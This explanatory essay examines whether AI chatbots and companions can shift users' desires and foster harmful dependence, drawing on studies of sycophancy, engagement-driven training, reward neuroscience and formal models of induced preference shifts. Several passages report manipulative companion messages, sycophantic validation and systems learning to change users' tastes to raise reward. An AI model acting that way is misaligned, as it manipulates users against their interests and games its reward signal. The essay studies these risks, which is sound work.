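# Whether advanced AI could manipulate human desires and create dependence that erodes productivity and social organisation

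## The worry and how it can be tested

Many people now talk to chatbots for company. These chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An AI companion, such as Replika or Xiaoice, is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people also confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which handle many kinds of task. More than half a billion people had downloaded companion products by May 2025, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, and the firms report tens of millions of monthly users.

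General-purpose AI assistants may matter more here than purpose-built companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose AI, and only 5% had used a purpose-built companion.

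The worry is that such systems could change what people want from each other, and that enough people would come to depend on them for a whole society to suffer. Parts of it appear in Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, who collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Under overreliance they list emotional or material dependence and weaker social ties. Under loss of agency they list enfeeblement, the loss of skill and self-reliance that comes from handing over more and more decisions. Put in order, the worry makes four claims:

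1. AI systems can influence people's desires, including the desires for intimacy, approval and company.
2. Training methods and business incentives push the systems towards doing so.
3. Some users become dependent as a result, and the dependence harms them.
4. Enough dependence of this kind lowers what people produce and weakens how they organise themselves.

### One lonely user

Suppose a man moves to a city where he knows nobody and spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. The company tracks engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, in minutes, messages or return visits. It adjusts the model to give more of the kinds of reply associated with long conversations. The man leaves after two minutes when he asks a practical question, but stays for an hour when he complains about a colleague and the model takes his side. After some rounds of adjustment, the model takes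 his side more often.

It is unclear whether the chatbot has changed his desires. He may have wanted an hour of company all along, which the chatbot supplied. The claim about influence requires a preference shift, meaning a change in what he wants that the system itself caused. For example, using the chatbot might make him find his colleagues tiresome because they argue back. If chatbots cannot cause such shifts, the incentives cannot lead them to change what people want.

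If companion apps can influence what users want, it matters what the company gains from it. Some apps charge $10 to $20 a month for extra features. A flat fee rewards the firm for keeping users subscribed, but extra hours of talk only add to its computing bill. A firm that sells advertising has a stronger reason to want users to talk for longer. If a firm had neither incentive, the influence would be a side effect, and the firm would lose nothing by training it away.

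Dependence also might not follow. A user might talk to the app every night through one winter, then make friends in the spring and forget it. Or he might keep talking to it and still sleep, work and answer invitations. Even if he stays up late, does his job badly and lets the invitations lapse, society would produce less only if a great many users did the same and their losses outweighed whatever other users gain. The hours would also have to come out of work, sleep, study or human company, which researchers call displacement, because his employer loses nothing if they come out of television.

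The steps in this argument do not strictly follow from one another. People get hooked on things that nobody designed to hold them, so dependence could arise without the incentive. The incentive gives the firm a reason to leave the problem unfixed or make it worse.

### Manipulation, persuasion and good products

A chatbot can influence people without manipulating them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and co-authors describe possible notions of manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. All four apply to the man and his chatbot, and each raises a difficulty.

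The incentive exists if changing a user's moods or desires would raise the model's score in training, but that alone does not show that training found a way to do it. Intent is hard to ascribe to a program, though it helps to ask whether the model would still side with the user if doing so did not raise its score. Covertness means that the user does not know how training shaped the replies to keep them engaged. Harm means that the user ends up worse off, but it is unclear whose standard should apply, since the user's own may have changed along with their desires.

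Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* treats covertness as too strict a requirement, since some clear cases of manipulation happen in plain view. For example, an AI companion that tells its user how lonely it will be if he logs off hides very little. To meet this objection, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by exploiting a weakness or hiding its aim, instead of by giving the person reasons. Because this definition leaves out harm, researchers can show in an experiment that a chatbot manipulates people without first settling whether those people are worse off.

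*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) follows Daniel Susser and co-authors in distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion offers reasons or information, and coercion uses a threat to limit a person's options. In both cases the person can see what is going on and choose accordingly, whereas manipulation often works through false beliefs or without the person's awareness.

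A good product raises engagement too. If the chatbot gives the man sound advice about his lease, he will come back, and the usage figures will look the same as if it had flattered him. Rising engagement is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. The content of the exchange is better evidence. Claire Boine, a law researcher, told *Nature*, in an article republished by *Scientific American*, that two minutes after she downloaded Replika the app messaged her: "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" The message gives her no reason to return based on what the app can do for her, and it plays on the ordinary reluctance to let someone down.

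### Dependence and heavy use

Emotional dependence means needing an AI system for comfort or company and feeling distress when it is unavailable, which is different from using one a lot. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reserves the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or damage to daily life, and warns against treating frequent use as an illness. *GAI hallucinations and user dependence* makes the same point with the example of a productive user who turns to AI often and has no trouble limiting it. People can also keep wanting to use AI after they stop enjoying it, which psychologists call wanting without liking, and measuring minutes of use cannot detect that either.

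Researchers try to separate dependence from harm with questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study, measures emotional dependence with questions about whether people always need the chatbot to be available and whether they could bear to lose access. A separate scale measures problematic use, with questions about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, delayed tasks and lying to family about the habit. Someone who scored high on the first scale and low on the second would be dependent without obvious harm, so the claim that AI creates harmful dependence needs evidence of both.

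Many studies don't keep these distinctions clear. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" used interchangeably. It sorted the research into three strands: compulsive use, handing over one's thinking, and emotional dependence. More than half of the studies sampled college or university students, so a finding about "AI dependence" may apply to coursework but not to loneliness.

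### How developers train chatbots on ratings

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust it to produce answers like the good ones in a set of example prompts and answers. They then train it on ratings, a process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers score them with a set of reward signals, and they update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. Training on user feedback means adjusting the model towards whatever users rate highly or respond to.

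If lonely people give a thumbs-up to replies that comfort them, training on that feedback makes comforting replies more common, whether or not the comfort does them any good. This happens even though nothing in the procedure refers to loneliness or desire. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes training a model to win thumbs-up from users, after which it gave harmful replies in rare cases. Kirk and colleagues also point out that developers typically train models on approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on using them for months.

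Such training may produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit. If the man's colleague really did treat him badly, agreeing with him is accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

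OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and within days the company began to withdraw it. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the company had tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but people can like a model because it flatters them, so this result could not rule out sycophancy.

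The extent to which ratings cause sycophancy in general is less clear than this episode suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. In nine comparisons, the copy from before preference training scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the copy from after it, and preference training raised the score in only four. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement in this literature to the usual tests, which don't show whether a model changed its answer because the user's claim influenced it strongly or because it had little confidence in the answer to begin with.

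In the three public datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, raters favoured the more agreeable response by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The case most relevant to the man with the colleague is one where a user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In such cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators of a dataset built to study diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The result seems to depend a good deal on who does the rating. None of this work covers a firm that trains on how long its own users stay, which is the version of the incentive that the worry depends on.

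### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to what the researchers did. What the trial shows depends on the comparison. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared one chatbot session with filling in questionnaires, so it can show whether the session had an effect, but not whether a phone call to a friend would have had the same one. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of a model that were more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model showed personality, claimed feelings, disclosed things about itself and signalled interest in the user. Everyone in that trial talked to an AI, so the random assignment does not show how using AI compares with not using it. The researchers also compared people who chatted for a month with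 a different group who chatted once, but they did not assign people to these two groups at random, and they say that this comparison does not show cause.

Trials often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores usually spread around their average, so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. The breakup trial was designed to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, described in its paper as small to moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size would put the average treated person ahead of about 62% of the comparison group.

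For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often give an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and 1 means no difference. It is easy to mistake for a ratio of the chances themselves. At the end of the month-long study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, with an odds ratio of 2.02 compared with people who had chatted once. These figures imply that roughly 28% of the people who had chatted once did so. The month-long participants were therefore a little over 50% more likely to say goodbye, although Kirk and colleagues describe them as twice as likely.

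Usage logs record what large numbers of people did without relying on their memory, but they contain almost nothing about life away from the screen. When logs or surveys link heavy use to loneliness, the link may be a selection effect in which people who were already lonely or distressed use the product more, in which case the correlation does not show that use causes harm. The same problem can arise in a trial. The MIT Media Lab's trial of ChatGPT, with nearly 1,000 participants, found that heavy users were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers assigned people to versions of the chatbot, but participants chose how much to talk to it, so this finding is also only a correlation.

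Surveys can measure feelings that usage logs don't record, but most question people only once, so they can't show whether heavy use or loneliness came first. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 404 people in which problematic use statistically linked longer sessions to loneliness. The paper takes this to suggest that intense use might worsen loneliness, but the same figures would fit loneliness leading to longer sessions. Recruitment also introduces bias, since people who answer a call in a Replika fan group are unlikely to be typical users. Yan graded 22 empirical studies by how well they could support claims about the direction of the effect, and rated 16 as lower, six as moderate and none as high. Yan worked alone and without a reproducible search, so the grades are one reader's judgement. Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence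 of direction because they can check whether heavy use came before the loneliness.

A case report can show that something happens. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of its users, many of them in deep grief for a partner they knew was a program. Their accounts showed this grief more clearly than an average would have. But grieving users had more reason to respond than those who simply switched to another app, so the responses can't be used to estimate how common such grief was.

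None of these designs can test the fourth claim, about society. Researchers cannot give AI companions to one country and withhold them from another. National figures on output, friendship or membership of associations change for many reasons, and a few per cent of users in serious trouble might not show up in them at all. Anyone who argues for the fourth claim has to infer it from findings about individuals, with assumptions about how many people are affected, how much each of them loses and what they would otherwise have done with the time.

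## The biology of wanting company and approval

People sometimes call the longing for company a biochemical desire and suggest that chatbots exploit the chemistry. The longing is biochemical in the trivial sense that every desire, including the desire to finish a crossword, depends on brain chemistry. A more specific claim is that particular chemical systems drive people to seek company and approval, and that a chatbot's replies activate those systems. The strongest claim, and the only one that describes a preference shift, is that repeated use changes the systems, as addictive drugs do, so that the user wants the chatbot more than before.

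### Wanting and liking

Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Kent Berridge recalls that experiments he and his colleagues ran on rats in the late 1980s led them to stop believing that dopamine was the source of pleasure. Most neuroscientists once held that belief, and it is still popular with the public.

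To test whether dopamine causes pleasure, researchers needed a way to measure pleasure in rats. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so the researchers counted these reactions. They then destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward pathways. These rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they licked their lips as much as before when researchers put sugar in their mouths. They had lost the drive to seek food but still enjoyed its taste.

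Raising dopamine strengthens the drive to get a reward. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, describes rats that ran more eagerly towards sweet food, ate more of it and worked harder for it, although changing dopamine did not reliably change how much animals liked a reward. Liking depends more on opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own endorphins. When Berridge's group injected an opioid drug into a small spot in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the brain, rats licked their lips more at the taste of sugar. Opioids can also increase wanting, so wanting and liking don't each have their own chemical.

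Experiments on people fit the same pattern. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), people who took drugs that block dopamine receptors rated food, cocaine or heroin just as pleasurable, but said they wanted less of it.

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson call the dopamine-driven kind of wanting "incentive salience". It is the pull of a reward, or a cue for it, on a person's attention and behaviour, and it can conflict with what the person has decided to do. For example, a man who has decided to go to sleep may still feel drawn to his phone when it lights up.

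Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction is that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system hypersensitive to the drug and its cues, so that users want the drug more without liking it more. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, they point out that if dopamine caused pleasure, a hypersensitive user would enjoy the drug more and could get by on less of it, which is not how addiction looks. The theory is still disputed for some drugs. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) defend it against researchers who argue that opioid addiction does not need the dopamine system.

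It is unclear whether wanting would diverge from liking in someone who takes no drug. The 2025 review argues that people normally want things in proportion to how rewarding they are, and that exceptions mostly occur when something artificially interferes with dopamine, as cocaine and amphetamine do. If so, most people who keep going back to a chatbot do so because they enjoy it. But researchers also apply the theory to gambling, which involves no drug. A month-long trial, described in a later section, measured wanting and liking separately in chatbot users.

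### Oxytocin and opioids in human bonding

Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. Some human experiments support a milder version of the popular claim that it makes people trust and love each other. *Oxytocin*, a 2022 review, describes a study in which men faced a stressful social task. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose less in men who received both an oxytocin nasal spray and support from another person than in men who received only one or neither. In another experiment, children who saw or heard their mothers after a stressful task had more oxytocin and less cortisol than children who had no contact with theirs.

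However, the same review reports that oxytocin can amplify stress in surroundings a person sees as hostile. The most famous human result came in 2005, when Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who sniffed oxytocin entrusted more money to strangers. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with several hundred people and found no overall increase in trust.

One hypothesis is that company soothes people by releasing the brain's own opioids, and that separation hurts partly because opioid levels fall. Tristen Inagaki and colleagues tested part of this in 2016 by giving healthy volunteers naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The volunteers reported feeling less socially connected than they did on a placebo. This small experiment suggests that opioids contribute to the feeling of connection, though it does not show what kinds of company release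 them.

### Unpredictable rewards

When a monkey receives an unexpected drop of juice, its dopamine cells fire in a burst. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, the cells fire at the light instead and hardly respond to the juice. A reward that stays uncertain keeps producing the burst. Uncertain rewards also make behaviour persistent. Pigeons that get food after an unpredictable number of pecks keep pecking long after the food stops.

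*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links wanting to the anticipation of a reward and liking to the outcome. On this view, a gambler at a slot machine could feel a strong urge before each spin and little pleasure after it.

Much of what companion apps offer is predictable, although a chatbot's replies vary and an app can send a message or picture unexpectedly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) counts constant availability and reliable validation among the apps' distinctive features. If people came back mainly because of unpredictability, a companion that always answers warmly should draw them back less than a friend who answers only on some days.

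A firm that deliberately made its companion less reliable, for example by having it turn cold now and then, might also make users insecure. De Freitas suggests that inconsistent support can leave people anxious about a relationship and more eager for reassurance, although his example is an app update that changes the companion's personality, and firms release such updates for other reasons.

### Supernormal stimuli

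In the 1950s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described supernormal stimuli, exaggerated versions of a natural cue that provoke a stronger response than the real thing. *Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023), an essay for the Danish newspaper *Politiken*, applies the idea to AI. Songbirds prefer to sit on large, colourful eggs, which usually hold the healthiest chicks. If someone puts a bigger, brighter fake in the nest, the bird will sit on it and let its own eggs go cold. Males of one Australian beetle species try to mate with brown beer bottles and die on them in the sun.

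The essay compares these cases to pornography, to processed food with tuned amounts of salt, sugar and fat, and to chatbots that look like ideal company. People readily see minds where there are none, even in moving triangles, so a machine that talks warmly might trigger responses that evolved for dealing with other people.

The analogy makes it plausible that people could respond to a chatbot as company while knowing that it is a program, since people can respond to a cue without first forming a belief about its source. It doesn't show that chatbots are supernormal stimuli. To show that, researchers would have to pick out a cue, such as attentiveness, and find that an exaggerated version of it provokes a stronger response than real people do. The fake egg passes this test because the bird chooses it over its own. Results with chatbots are mixed. De Freitas cites one study in which an AI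 companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and another in which daily texting with a randomly chosen student peer relieved it more than texting with a chatbot.

The comparison with the fake egg also leaves out people's ability to learn. A user who finds that a chatbot never helps him move house can go out and look for friends. Someone who prefers a chatbot for an hour in the evening may also lose little, whereas a bird that prefers the fake egg loses its chicks. Søgaard and his co-authors offer the comparison as a way to understand intimacy with AI, and report no experiment of their own on it.

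### Signals of attention and approval

A simpler possibility is that people find attention rewarding and chatbots supply a great deal of it. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) compared the messages users sent to companion chatbots with the replies, and found that the chatbots matched the user's dominant emotion far more often than chance. An angry or sad message tends to get a reply in the same mood, which can look like understanding.

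Neuroscientists treat approval as a reward, but they usually make participants believe it comes from people. In *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing* (2025), participants sent in a photograph and then guessed, in a brain scanner, which of their peers had "liked" them. The peers did not exist, but 85% of participants were highly engaged and believed they did. *Functional Connectivity During Social Reward Processing in Autistic and Neurotypical Adolescents* (2026) used a text chat in which a supposed peer, or a computer, replied with or without interest. Results about a supposed peer do not necessarily apply to chatbot users, who know they are not talking to a person.

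Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people as they received one-adjective verdicts on their personality. The verdicts were random, but the participants thought they came from another person, ChatGPT, or "AICA-2", supposedly a new AI capable of consciousness.

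About 400 milliseconds after a verdict appeared, a brain response associated with evaluating emotional material was larger for verdicts attributed to a human than for those attributed to either AI. The difference between the human and ChatGPT was 0.38 standard deviations. An earlier response, associated with attention, was larger for AICA-2 than for ChatGPT, and this gap was wider in people who thought AICA-2 more conscious. A companion that claims to have feelings might therefore hold attention better than one that doesn't. Yet participants rated praise as about equally pleasant whoever they thought had sent it. Neither response measures dopamine or opioids, and receiving a random adjective is very different from talking to a chatbot that remembers a user's bad week.

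### Attachment and caregiving

Attachment theory also offers an explanation for the pull of a companion, without referring to brain chemistry. It began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and holds that stress or discomfort triggers an innate drive to seek out someone who seems reliable or protective. De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, argues that users of AI companions show all the usual signs of attachment: they try to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and gain confidence from it to do other things.

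In a study that De Freitas co-wrote, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. The Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology the researchers asked about, though less than a pet. These users had chosen to keep Replika, so they may not be typical. De Freitas considers the evidence that companions give people confidence to be the most tentative.

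De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine attractions that people usually find in different places. A dog is always available and never judges its owner, but it can't tell him that his anger is reasonable. A friend can, but isn't always available and sometimes disagrees. The comparison rests on De Freitas's own classification of what pets, people, celebrities and objects offer.

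His newer proposal is that AI companions also appeal to a separate drive to protect and comfort someone who appears distressed, for example by acting hurt when the user tries to log off (a later section covers experiments on such farewells). If both drives are active, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need help. De Freitas thinks this could draw users away from other people, because they give the AI the care they would otherwise give to family and friends. He suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable.

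De Freitas predicts that an AI companion's appeals for care will keep users talking for longer if researchers strengthen their attachment to it, for example by personalising it. De Freitas also predicts that guilt or a sense of responsibility towards the AI will help to explain why heavy users withdraw from people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek from it.

The prediction about guilt distinguishes the two accounts better than the prediction about longer conversations. Attached users might stay longer after any reminder that they are about to lose the companion, so longer conversations would fit either account unless the experiment also included a warm goodbye that expressed no need. Guilt is imperfect evidence too, because people who have already withdrawn from their friends may come to feel responsible for the AI as the only company they have left.

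A more direct test would vary who seems to be in distress. On the attachment account, people should turn to the companion after a bad day, whether or not it seems to need them. On the caregiving account, they should stay with a companion that seems upset even when they feel fine and get little from it. Researchers could randomly assign people to a companion that comforts them and asks for nothing, or to one that asks for care and offers little comfort. If people stayed just as long with the needy companion, comfort could not be the whole explanation.

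### Brain activity and hormones during chatbot use

A psychometric scale of attachment to AI records how people answer questions about their feelings, so it cannot show which parts of the brain are involved. *Positive psychology 4.0* nevertheless cites such a scale as proof that bonds with AI "engage the same neural architectures as human attachment".

Direct measurements are rare. The closest is an unpublished study by Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton University, described in her slides *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*. She used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to scan 23 people while each held 40 spoken conversations. The participants thought some partners were human and others were AI, but every partner was a language model with the same instructions.

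In *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?*, Metzgar reports that the first 15 participants felt more connected to partners they believed were human (an average rating of 2.72) than to those labelled AI (2.40). Both partners were the same model, so the label probably made the difference. The slides also include brain maps for the two labels, but Metzgar designed the study to examine regions that people use to think about other minds, and has not yet published the analysis, so we can learn little from it about reward or bonding.

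Labels may not explain everything. Metzgar's slides also cite *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that the brain network for thinking about minds responded differently to chatbot and human text even when readers could not tell them apart.

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity in five- and six-year-olds as they told stories with a GPT-4 chatbot presented as a cartoon red panda. The children wore a cap of light sensors that measured blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Among the 18 children with usable recordings, those who thought the panda was better able to see and hear showed more activity in an area linked to understanding other minds when they were alone with it. Children with more activity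 there also tended to say afterwards that they felt scared. The sensors did not cover the deep brain regions that have been the focus of most research on wanting and liking.

There is more evidence on robots, and most of it suggests that people find talking to other people more rewarding. CNRS's *Speaking with a robot is not as pleasant* (2019) reported that talking to a person activated the brain's social reward system more than talking to a robot did. *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity* (Chaminade and Spatola, 2022) found that activity in the hypothalamus, which makes oxytocin, rose with the happiness on a human partner's face but not on a robot's. Both results come from the same recordings of 24 people, so neither independently confirms the other. The robot's facial movements were also mostly random, and people may have ignored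 its smiles because they were unrelated to the conversation.

PubMed searches for hormone measurements during chatbot use turn up only studies of robots, which people can touch, unlike text chatbots. The results of these studies are mixed. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, oxytocin fell in people who touched a robot seal, and those with the lowest levels were the most willing to meet it again. Stress can raise oxytocin, so the researchers suggest that the robot had relaxed people who arrived tense. *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* found the reverse pattern with LOVOT, a companion robot that people pick up and stroke. In *The Potential of a Robot Presence in Close Relationship* (2025), oxytocin after painful heat was higher with a robot present, but that measurement came later in the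 session than the one without the robot. If oxytocin can either rise or fall as people warm to a machine, a change in it is poor evidence of bonding.

The claim that chatbots act on these chemical systems is therefore an inference from other cases, each of which differs from a chatbot in an important way. Drugs can make the dopamine system hypersensitive, but they act on it chemically, while a chatbot can reach it only through what the user reads, sees or hears. Gambling creates compulsion without a drug, but gamblers play for uncertain sums of money. Approval on social media usually comes from other people, and human bonds involve touch and someone who can be hurt. The lab studies that found weaker responses to machines do not rule out a strong effect, because they lasted only an hour or two and used an unfamiliar partner, while some people talk to the same companion for years. Inagaki's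 experiment would be easy to adapt for these long-term users. If naltrexone made them feel less connected to their companion, that would be the first good evidence that the companion's comfort depends on the brain's own opioids.

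## Why a system rewarded for engagement might change what people want

Developers train chatbots to get a response from people, such as a thumbs-up, a long conversation or a renewed subscription. Training that measures only this response rewards a chatbot for getting more of it, whether by serving the wants people already have or by changing people so that they respond more.

Much of the formal work on this problem concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show each user. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that its developers score on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The score rises if the system gets better at predicting, but it also rises if the articles it shows make users more predictable. The paper calls the second a form of cheating, because the system has changed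 the task instead of solving it, but the developers specified only the score, which doesn't rule this out.

### Total reward when preferences can change

Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In the version of their model closest to engagement, training looks for the policy that maximises

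$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}\right], \qquad r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where:

- $t$ counts the steps, which could be replies or days, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward;
- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, such as the conversation so far, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows it;
- $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, such as a reply;
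- $\theta_t$ is the user's state of mind at step $t$, which covers any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the action;
- $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, such as a rating or a number of minutes, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the rule that sets it for a user in that state of mind;
- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that could happen by chance under that policy.

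The model also includes a rule for how things change, $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action. An action therefore adds to the total by earning a reward now and also affects it by helping to determine $\theta_{t+1}$, on which later rewards depend. If $\theta$ never changed, the system could raise the total only by giving the user more of what they already valued, but when $\theta$ can change, the best policy may move the user into a state of mind that yields higher rewards.

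In one of the paper's examples, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him afterwards. Converting him therefore gives the system its highest total over three or more steps, though over a single step it scores higher by leaving him alone.

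In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat this as a case of a more general problem, in which a system can influence the source of its own reward. They describe a grid in which a program should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. Some squares contain switches that set how much each object is worth. The highest-scoring policy is to set the switches so that the program earns reward for both objects, then collect both. When a chatbot's reward comes from a user's response, the user's tastes correspond to the switches.

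Everitt and his co-authors look for incentives of this kind by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows leads from the system's action, through the user's preferences, to the reward, then the system has no incentive to change the preferences. If there is such a chain, the system may have that incentive, but the diagram alone isn't enough to tell, because the size of the effects also matters.

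### A thirty-day example

Suppose that a company has two chatbots, and that the reward is minutes of use. The neutral one gets 20 minutes a day from a typical user for 30 days, or 600 minutes in all. The relationship-seeking one gets only 18 minutes on the first day, because the user finds it a little forward. But he gradually comes to want its company, and his use grows by 2% a day. The total is

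$$18 \times \frac{1.02^{30} - 1}{0.02} \approx 730 \text{ minutes.}$$

A learner that looks one day ahead picks the neutral chatbot, since 20 is more than 18. The relationship-seeking chatbot's running total overtakes the neutral one's at 12 days, so a learner that looks a month ahead picks the relationship-seeking chatbot instead.

A system rewarded for engagement can learn to change what a user wants without any intent to manipulate. It only has to compare two engagement totals, and doesn't need to represent the user's loneliness or even the fact that the user has desires.

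The growth could not continue for long, since at 2% a day the user would be talking round the clock within eight months, but the argument doesn't depend on it continuing. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper proves a theorem for a simple case in which the user has two possible states of mind and the system can move him irreversibly from one to the other. If the average reward the system can get after the change is higher than the best it can get without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes him. If the man's use levelled off at 21 minutes a day, the extra minute each day would eventually make up for the initial loss.

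The example simply stipulates that the man's wants have changed, which rising minutes alone would not show.

### Whether learning systems find the strategy

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested whether a system would learn that changing people increases its reward. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward over time. A standard algorithm of this kind learned to make recommendations that shifted simulated users' tastes.

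Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that looked one step ahead with one that used reinforcement learning to plan further ahead. The long-term system pushed simulated users towards a narrow range of tastes that made their choices less random and allowed it to engage them more. Its average engagement score was 7.49, against 5.71 for the one-step system. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' original tastes, the long-term system got −0.08 and the one-step system got 1.99. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less.

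In both studies the users were simulated. Carroll and his co-authors also say that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on the incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can find the strategy where it exists and pays, but not how often it pays with real people. (The next section covers experiments that trained language models on feedback or engagement.)

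### Training on short exchanges

The usual training on brief exchanges doesn't reward a chatbot for responses that get a worse rating today but increase use next month. It also can't teach a chatbot any form of influence that takes ten conversations to work, because no training example spans ten conversations.

However, some influence works within a single exchange. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply that changes their minds can get a better rating. Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that sycophancy can arise this way, when flattery or an authoritative tone persuades the rater to prefer the reply.

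Developers can also reward long-term effects when they choose between systems. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If the program cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. The researchers trained programs to maximise only their score on the current step, so they should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did. Then the researchers added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and keeps replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Those that happened to cooperate were more likely to be receiving the point from their previous move when the procedure compared scores, so it copied them.

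A chatbot company could get the same result without planning to. It might train several versions on single replies, test each on real users for a month, and release the one that people used most. In the thirty-day example, the company would release the relationship-seeking version, even though that version was trained only on single replies.

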